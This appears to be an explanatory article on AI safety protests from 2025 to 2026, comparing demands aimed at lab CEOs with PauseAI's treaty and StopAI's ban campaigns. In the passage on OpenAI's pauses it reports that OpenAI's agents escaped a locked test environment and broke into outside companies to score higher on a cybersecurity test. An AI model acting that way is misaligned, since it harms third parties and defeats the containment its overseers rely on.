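# Should AI safety protesters direct demands at lab CEOs or at governments?

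## The September 2025 hunger strikes and what they demanded

AI safety protests are public demonstrations against the development of ever more capable artificial intelligence. The organisers mainly fear that systems more capable than people will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They agree more about the danger than about whom to pressure. Some direct their demands at the chief executives of the labs, the companies that develop frontier models (AI models that match or exceed the most capable so far). Others want governments to pass a law or sign a treaty that would bind every lab.

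The disagreement stems from the labs' own claim that they are in a race that none of them can leave alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition along these lines, asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The headline refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs both believe that a slower race would be safer. If the rival keeps going, a lab that slows down loses ground and the world is hardly any safer. If the rival slows down, a lab that keeps going wins the market. Keeping going looks better in both cases, so both labs do it and end up with an outcome neither wanted. A chief executive who accepts this reasoning can tell protesters to take their demands to the other labs or to the government. Governments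 can give a similar answer, since American policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

The events of September 2025 centered on two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is led by Dario Amodei, who founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI executives. Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate. In July 2026, Hassabis called for an American watchdog able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Both men had signed a short public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The protesters emphasized those signatures, which meant they had only to persuade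 the two men to act on a danger both had already acknowledged.

Three groups recur in the dispute. PauseAI wants governments to halt frontier development until it can go ahead safely, and its code of conduct requires members to obey the law. According to Morgan (2026), StopAI favours civil disobedience (openly and nonviolently breaking the law in protest) and seeks a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, and on anything stronger. Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major lab to commit to a pause if all the other major labs credibly pause too. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) recounts the group's July 2026 march in San Francisco.

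### Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old former jewellery business owner from Florida, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices on Howard Street in San Francisco. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*.

He was an experienced protester. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to get a public official, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to declare a climate emergency. More recently, police had arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. Business Insider, in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), introduced him as the founder of StopAI. He had helped to start the group, but Morgan writes that he left it in August 2025 amid internal disputes, which makes the strike his own protest rather than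 a StopAI campaign.

On the first day, Reichstadter gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Amodei. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) dates the delivery to 2 September. By his own account, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the race that Anthropic was part of. Reichstadter told Zhou that if Amodei would not do that, Amodei should meet him in person and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger.

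The San Francisco Standard lists these requests as three separate demands: stop endangering lives, use the company's resources to halt the race through international negotiations, and explain. Reichstadter, however, described the explanation as a fallback. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he said on the ninth day, in an interview for Wilkins' *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Halting its main line of research was an enormous thing to ask of Anthropic, but a conversation was a much smaller request, and Reichstadter said he would stay until he got one.

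His public statement, printed in full in the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, was broader than the letter. He called on Anthropic's directors and employees, as well as its management, to repair harm that AI had already done and to make sure the public understood the danger. He also urged everyone else who saw the risk to speak openly about it.

The remedy he described to Zhou was an agreement between the world's superpowers to prohibit the development of advanced AI. Companies can't sign such an agreement, but he wanted Amodei to stop developing advanced AI and to help bring the agreement about.

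A commenter on the LessWrong post conceded that the most reckless company would seem a more natural target, but gave several reasons for protesting at Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. StopAI's earlier actions had caused trouble at OpenAI, and guards there would probably have removed a striker sooner. Many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them. Amodei had presented himself as unusually frank about AI risk and would look inconsistent if the company treated the striker badly. The commenter also thought that Reichstadter had a much better chance of a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and that the protest would probably spread to other labs.

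The protest spread within days, but the meeting did not happen. Anthropic made no public response, and Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days. The protest had begun with a letter to one executive, but in his closing message, which Morgan quotes, he attacked the "corrupt and inept governments" that he believed were protecting the industry.

### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind

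Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old from France, began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters around 5 September. He had studied AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024, had worked as an engineer, and was now making short videos about AI policy. Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam and joined him about two days later. Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, although Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the protests beforehand.

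The London statements open much as Reichstadter's did, by describing an emergency and calling on the company's management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. Trazzi and Sheremet then each made a narrower request, asking Hassabis by name to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Trazzi told Business Insider that this was "my only ask" and argued that if enough lab leaders said this publicly, the result would be global coordination around a pause.

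Trazzi did not always word his demand the same way. In writing, he asked for a halt to *development*, but he told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more frontier models if the other labs also stopped. A lab that stops releasing models can still train stronger ones and use them in-house, so much of the danger remains for someone who fears losing control of the systems. By April 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic's still unreleased Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The written version is the better guide to the demand, since Sheremet used it too.

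Trazzi stopped on 11 September, about a week in, after fainting and on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet had said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. He was still outside the building on 13 September, when a San Francisco Standard reporter listened to Reichstadter advise him on nutrition over a video call. Trazzi said that Google and DeepMind employees had stopped to offer their support. The company did not respond, and the London protest ended without the statement it had sought from Hassabis.

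### How far apart the two demands were

Reichstadter asked for a unilateral pause, in which one lab stops regardless of what the others do, and for an effort to end the race for everyone. Trazzi and Sheremet asked only for a public statement that DeepMind would accept a conditional pause.

Agreeing would have required a much larger sacrifice from Amodei than from Hassabis. If Amodei had agreed to stop, Anthropic would have given up its next model at once, with no assurance that OpenAI, Google or anyone else would do the same. By the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, no lab can risk stopping alone. DeepMind could have kept training new models after Hassabis made the statement, because the commitment would have taken effect only once all the other major labs had agreed. By then, the usual reason for refusing, that rivals would race ahead, would have largely disappeared.

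The promise would be easy to make but might achieve nothing, because DeepMind would have to act only if the other labs agreed. One critic argued at the time that they would not agree unless the US government told them to. The request also did not specify which companies count as major or how anybody would check that a rival had stopped. However, everyone could tell whether Hassabis had granted it, because he would have to make a specific statement. Reichstadter's main request had no comparable test, since it asked an executive to do everything in his power to stop a race.

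The contrast is smaller given that Reichstadter would have settled for a meeting, which would have taken an hour of Anthropic's time and caused some embarrassment. Each company could therefore have met a striker's minimum request without delaying any models, and neither did. That is weak evidence about what Amodei or Hassabis thought of a pause, because a company may turn down a hunger striker's small request simply to avoid encouraging the next striker.

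### Place, addressee and demand

Press reports confused the two strikers' demands almost immediately. Business Insider wrote in a photo caption that Trazzi was demanding a halt to AI development, though the same article quoted his much narrower request. The San Francisco Standard made the opposite mistake and attributed Trazzi's conditional request to both men. The strikers were partly responsible for the confusion, since the sign beside Trazzi read "Deepmind stop the AI race", which fits either demand.

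Such mix-ups are easy because a protest has at least three parts that can vary separately: the place where people gather, the person or body they ask to act, and the demand itself. In September 2025 the strikers sat outside the offices of the companies whose leaders they were addressing, so it was natural to talk about "protesting at the labs" as though the location showed whom they wanted to act.

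At the walkout of 20 October 2026, protesters gathered at a lab but directed their demand at the federal government. About two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". They wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for the technology, as KQED reported in *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August to push for federal legislation.

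Rallies took place in 50 American cities and college campuses on the same day. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists mostly universities as sites, among them Brown, Johns Hopkins and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students walked out there because they were students there, not because anyone thought a university could freeze AI. Those in Boston were calling for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

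| Protest | Place | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter, September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Amodei and Anthropic's staff | Stop, and work to end the race; failing that, explain in person |
| Trazzi and Sheremet, September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Hassabis | Say publicly that DeepMind will halt if the other major labs agree to |
| PauseAI UK and others, February 2026 | Offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | CEOs of leading AI companies | Publicly support a pause |
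| National walkout, October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco, and sites across the US | Congress | Freeze development until there are rules |

Groups that direct their demands at different targets can still protest together. Stop the AI Race directs its demand at lab CEOs, yet one of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at the San Francisco rally, and Irreplaceable's web page lists the group as a partner in a campaign whose message is that the people, "not big tech CEOs", should determine the future of AI. The page also quotes Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the dangers of AI. The campaign uses their statements as evidence but addresses its request to somebody else.

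Some demands are not addressed to anyone in particular. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the sign-up form for a workshop at MIT a week before the walkout, describes the aim as a pause in AI development until a plan exists for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. It does not specify who should pause development or write the plan. A vague demand like this can bring in people who would disagree about the details, but no particular official or executive has to answer it.

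Protesters can also direct demands at companies when they ultimately want governments to act. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta and called on the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march, described such support as the first step towards binding international regulation. The marchers hoped that public statements from company leaders would make it easier for governments to legislate.

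## Pressing lab CEOs for a conditional pause

A protest for a conditional pause can only work in stages. Protesters first make silence awkward for one chief executive, who then publicly promises a conditional pause. Journalists and employees then ask rival executives whether they will do the same, and the rivals make matching statements. Next, somebody has to find a way to verify a lab's claim that it has stopped. The labs halt only after that, all at about the same time.

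In an online debate about the hunger strikes, one participant argued that protesters needed only one executive to respond, because those who stayed silent would then look like villains. Mikhail Samin, who criticised the strikes but belongs to the same movement, doubted that an answer from Hassabis would make Amodei look much worse. But he conceded that a journalist might then ask Amodei the same question, which would be harder to dodge.

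The idea of labs pausing together is older than the strikes. *Coordinated Pausing*, which dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain research if safety tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The protesters instead want the pause to start when the labs agree to it. It could then begin before a dangerous model appears, but the discovery of one would not by itself oblige any lab to stop.

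### When promises are enough

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both its market position and the world's safety.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both pausing. Promises alone don't change this, because if A believes B's promise to pause, A still does best by breaking its own.

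Suppose that racing alone yields 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lab that builds a superhuman system risks losing control of it. If B pauses, A now does better to pause too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still does better to race. Each lab therefore does best by matching the other, and would race only if it doubted that the other would pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better once *p* is above one half. Public statements could therefore be enough to get both labs to pause, if each lab believes the other's.

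If racing alone really does yield 4, someone has to penalize it. With an expected penalty of *f*, racing yields 4 − *f* against a pausing rival and 1 − *f* against a racing one, so pausing is best in both cases once *f* is above 1. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch cheating only half the time, the penalty itself has to be above 2.

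The condition in the protesters' demand protects a lab from the payoff of 0 for stopping alone, since it need not stop until its rival does. But the rival could still be tempted by the payoff of 4 for training while the other lab stops, and could announce a halt and carry on in secret. If auditors expose the cheating, the honest lab can start training again, but this does less harm to the cheating lab the further ahead that lab already is.

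Trazzi's approach makes sense if lab leaders believe their own warnings and keep going only because they don't trust one another to pause. If they would cheat given the chance, someone has to enforce the pause, and the labs are badly placed to do it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Governments can also punish companies that cheat. According to a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, and could set this up quickly, though the requirement wouldn't cover labs elsewhere.

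### Samin's objections and Trazzi's replies

The debate began in September 2025 on forums where effective altruists and rationalists discuss AI risk. Samin admired the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike succeeds when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that AI companies would not yield to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. Trazzi had asked Hassabis for one statement, which he thought reasonable given Hassabis's earlier comments on safety, and he expected that a company like DeepMind could agree to it.

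Samin then argued against the narrower request. He said the other labs were so unlikely to halt without an order from the US government that Hassabis's commitment would never take effect, although stating it would usefully signal DeepMind's position. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on the government to stop all the labs, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

Another participant, also sceptical of hunger strikes, saw the empty condition as an advantage. DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, because the other labs would refuse, and the movement would win a great deal of publicity. Samin answered that this still would not stop anyone. The empty condition also makes the promise weaker as a first step towards a real halt, because if everybody knows that DeepMind will never have to keep it, rival labs have little reason to think that DeepMind would pause.

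They disagreed about publicity too. Trazzi cited two articles in Business Insider and three interviews within 24 hours. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. He worried that the public would learn from a fast only that somebody is very frightened. He thought people need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. Others thought it was sensible to aim simply to get people talking about the danger, and that a few people willing to fast might be unusually well placed to do that.

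Before Trazzi began his hunger strike, one commenter told him that the game theory did not work, because DeepMind could ignore a striker who was not prepared to die, and a striker who died could no longer help the cause. According to this commenter, Trazzi essentially answered that others might join if he started. Sheremet did join, but a second striker outside DeepMind did not resolve the dilemma.

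Trazzi had offered to look back at the end of the year. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary, which he called the best follow-up he could give Samin. He pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and to support from DeepMind employees. This shows that the strike was noticed, but it doesn't address Samin's point that rivals would need a government to make them agree.

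### From one executive to every major lab

Campaigners then took the request to rival labs. Stop The AI Race (2026) called a march for 21 March in San Francisco, from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, which makes the Grok models. About 200 people took part. The organisers wrote that Hassabis had "taken the first step". They wanted Amodei, Altman and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, to make the same promise, but on the condition that every other lab in the world paused too, with independent auditors checking.

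The auditors filled a gap in the London demand, but the condition was also stricter, because if any lab in the world refused, no other lab would have to pause.

*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covers the second march, on 11 July, which went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 400 people took part. The organisers had brought together 13 groups and expected about half the marchers to come from outside the AI safety world, many of them opponents of data centres. Sloan, one of the marchers, came because the protest had a definite objective that somebody could conceivably meet. He would not have joined a protest against AI in general.

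### What lab leaders said and did

In 2026, lab leaders said a lot about slowing down, and it is easy to mistake their preferences for promises. The table separates their wishes, conditional commitments and actions.

| Date (2026) | Statement or act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis and Amodei say they would prefer a slower pace | Wish |
| January | Hassabis says he thinks he would advocate a pause if everyone joined | Conditional support, not a commitment |
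| February | Anthropic removes a pause commitment from its safety policy | Act, away from a pause |
| June | Anthropic "expects" it would pause if rivals verifiably did | Close to a conditional commitment |
| July | OpenAI pauses training after a security breach | Act, temporary |
| July | Employees and executives ask Washington for the means to slow down | Wish, addressed to government |
| August | OpenAI says it will slow work on its Astra model | Act, temporary |
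| September | Amodei calls for pacing and admits outside evaluators | Wish on speed, act on oversight |
| November | Anthropic reports a delay of at least six weeks | Act |

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said that it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting". Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* also reports the exchange that the protesters seized on. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered, "I think so." He added that a pause would take international collaboration, and Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

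Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for a statement that DeepMind *will halt* if the others agree. Hassabis said only that he would probably *advocate* a pause under an even stricter condition, that every country agreed. This was the closest he had come to their request, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more capable. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone "back and forth" on the value of slowing unilaterally.

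By June Anthropic was arguing for a pause that others would join. Its paper *When AI builds itself* described how far AI had taken over developing AI. Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small model's training, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

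Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option of a pause, and it promised to research ways for labs to verify that others had stopped. If such methods existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) noted that labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause was possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change which lab was in front.

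Sloan thought Anthropic's wording kept the spirit of the marchers' demand despite the extra clauses. The organisers objected that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it. Their objection was fair, since Anthropic could later say that its expectations had changed. Still, Anthropic had identified verification as what was missing and taken on some of the work of providing it, which is more than Hassabis offered at Davos.

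**OpenAI's pauses.** On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. In August the company said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had stopped or slowed without waiting for any rival, but only briefly and to deal with particular problems.

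"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July petition to Washington, came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder stressed that the signatories called only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Amodei signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, did too. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

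The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait while American labs slowed down. Others suspected big labs of using safety to keep out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said, "It is their company. They could just stop." Signatories could answer him by pointing to the first table above, in which a lab that stops alone gets 0. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from experts, that only neutral rules backed by government could hold every company to a slowdown and verify it.

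In September 2025, Samin proposed that protesters get lab leaders to ask the government to stop everyone. Ten months later, many of those leaders were asking the government for a weaker step in that direction. Amodei had already gone further in one respect by calling in June for mandatory safety tests and government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

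On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He laid out three steps: each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step unilaterally. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

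His rivals answered within hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees the company was considering slowing development. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial, counted Google DeepMind among the labs that had joined the call. Altman's promise on evaluators was a specific commitment, but the other replies were endorsements, and nobody promised to stop training if the others did.

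Critics questioned Amodei's motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow down, and doubted that the industry should police itself. A leader has something to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, so Amodei's sincerity is hard to judge from the proposal, though the proposal may still be sound.

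In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He cited the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is in tension with the company's June statement. One can want the option of a pause without wanting to use it now, but Stop the AI Race had asked Amodei to promise to use it, and he was moving away from such a promise.

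Amodei was slowing down in practice, however. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. These short delays suggest that slowing down alone for a few weeks hurts a leading lab but does not ruin it.

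Amodei's strategy behind the delay is for Anthropic to lead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remained unconvinced. He replied that leading also makes rivals race harder towards superintelligence, and that the practices they would copy are still far from adequate.

### Did the protests move them?

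In its March announcement, Stop the AI Race described the September request to Hassabis, reported his answer at Davos, and concluded, "Public pressure works." The timing supports this conclusion. Davos came four months after the London strike and before the security incidents of 2026, so those incidents cannot explain what Hassabis said there.

But Hassabis was answering a question on a panel, and his reported answer doesn't refer to the strike. Trazzi himself had argued that the request fitted Hassabis's earlier statements. If so, Hassabis might well have given the same answer a year earlier if asked. The strike may have made the question more likely to come up, but showing that it changed his answer would require more evidence, such as an earlier refusal or an account from somebody close to him.

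Seeking support among DeepMind staff is more promising, since labs depend on people who are hard to replace. Trazzi reported talks with two sympathetic employees and with David Silver, a prominent DeepMind researcher, who was vaguely sympathetic. One sceptic in the forum debate viewed the strike more favourably after hearing this. Samin did not, because he said some people at DeepMind already considered catastrophe very likely and he doubted that they would now act differently.

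The larger shift between June and September has more likely causes than protest. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He didn't mention protest, but that proves little by itself, since executives have little reason to credit protesters. Other accounts also suggest that the attack mattered, however. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described many people becoming far more alarmed as details of the incident emerged, and Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster development, said he had felt it "viscerally".

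Pressure from inside the labs also grew quickly, as the July letter showed. The release of GPT-6 Astra set off a debate within OpenAI about how fast it could safely move, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days before Amodei published his essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Some of these employees had walked past protesters on their way to work, but they could also observe the models much more closely than the protesters could.

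By September, the protesters were reacting to the executives. Amodei and Altman had asked the federal government to step in, but it had not responded. Stop the AI Race rallied again on 17 September, this time to press San Francisco officials. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd that morning at about two dozen.

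## Pressing governments: PauseAI's treaty and StopAI's ban

PauseAI has never expected a lab to stop on its own, and doesn't expect a country to either. Its *Theory of Change* argues that the company with the best model can charge far more for it, and that the leading country gains economic and strategic power. Politicians often know too little about the risks, and those who understand them might still refuse to slow their own country down. PauseAI therefore wants a halt that applies everywhere, and sees two ways to get one.

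PauseAI wants a treaty that a few countries would start negotiating, probably at a summit, and others would join later. Its volunteers lobby for it by emailing politicians, meeting them and staying in touch. The group points out that treaties have already banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Neither case is a close match, because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas PauseAI itself says the winner of the AI race stands to gain a great deal.

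The other way is to cut off the supply of chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that labs use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause, so it wants to lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. A single government could in principle slow every lab this way without waiting for other governments to agree. But labs would keep the chips they already own, and Google, which designs its own, could carry on without Nvidia as long as TSMC kept working. A small country that tried this would also face heavy pressure from larger ones.

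### What the treaty would require

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states to sign. It would set up an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and again before deploying it.

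Nobody could train a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee that it was safe. A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- it has more than a trillion parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's treaty would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. To catch cheats, inspectors would visit data centres and chip factories, track the location of chips and monitor electricity use, and governments would encourage whistleblowers to come forward. PauseAI accepts that there may be no way to control the systems it wants to pause, in which case the pause would never end.

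Labs passed GPT-4 long ago, so the treaty's terms would now prevent them from training new models even as good as the ones they already sell. That makes the treaty much harder to ask for than it was in 2023. The limit on operations also becomes less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. PauseAI foresaw this and expects that a potentially superintelligent model could one day cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It suggests restricting the publication of efficient training methods and perhaps limiting advances in computer hardware. Governments would then be policing research papers and consumer electronics as well as a few large data centres.

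### Why PauseAI still protests at labs

PauseAI staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where staff worked to influence governments, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's later protests at labs also served its political strategy by attracting press coverage and recruiting volunteers who could then lobby politicians.

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI's American branch and a smaller group called No AGI protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its policies, and the protesters wanted it to stop working with the Pentagon. OpenAI did not, and in June 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

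The June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind's London offices led to more. Google had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before, and PauseAI accused it of breaking them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter to Hassabis making the same complaint. TIME reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had not received access to the model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the press coverage was embarrassing in itself.

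The letter was a complaint about one company, but it also gave politicians something specific to sign and brought PauseAI's British branch closer to the legislators it needed. Several signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December. The branch had proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches.

The roughly 300 people who marched through London in February 2026 to press CEOs also criticised the British government. PauseAI complained that the government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced no legislation, "not even a consultation". In the following months, PauseAI's British branch campaigned for narrower measures, including a law making developers liable for harm and a system for reporting new kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack to the AI Security Institute.

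The branch hopes to eventually bring a million people to Westminster, enough to push the prime minister into opening treaty negotiations. It estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, growing from 300 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or almost seven years. The organisers are counting on a serious but survivable AI disaster to speed this up.

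### StopAI's ban and its blockades

Sam Kirchner, who ran No AGI, and Guido Reichstadter, who later went on hunger strike, wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US would not allow it. "I kicked them out," its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman. The two men founded StopAI in 2024. PauseAI US checks the signs at its own protests for anything that might suggest violence, such as pictures of blood, and assigns a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

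StopAI repeatedly blocked OpenAI's entrances between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained the front doors shut, and he and others sat in front of them until the police came. The offices were closed that day, a Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The blockade can't have held up much work, but it could attract attention.

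StopAI obstructs companies but addresses its demands to the state. In its written proposal, StopAI calls on governments to disband companies devoted to general-purpose AI (which would include OpenAI), destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, and ban such models permanently. It also wants a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI, staffed only by experts who believe that controlling a superhuman system is impossible. The agency would therefore start with a fixed position on the central scientific dispute.

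StopAI would start with the same limit as PauseAI, 10²⁵ operations, but wants to lower it to 10¹² for any neural network. A modern AI chip can perform 10¹² operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the lower limit would outlaw almost all useful machine learning, including the medical tools that PauseAI would spare. StopAI justifies the figure by comparing it with the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that computer was rated in operations per second, while the limit applies to the total number of operations.

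The proposal gives two accounts of how the ban would come about. In the main one, StopAI uses protest and civil disobedience to mobilise 3.5% of the population (about 12 million people in the United States), a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments. Elsewhere, StopAI argues that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. This second plan doesn't require the government's agreement, but it depends on the police not intervening.

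### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, over the blockades. All three admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team handed Altman a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed it the next month.

Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California, a defendant must also show that she faced an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. It was difficult to show an emergency when OpenAI's offices were closed that day, or the lack of a legal alternative when PauseAI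 was lawfully lobbying against the same danger.

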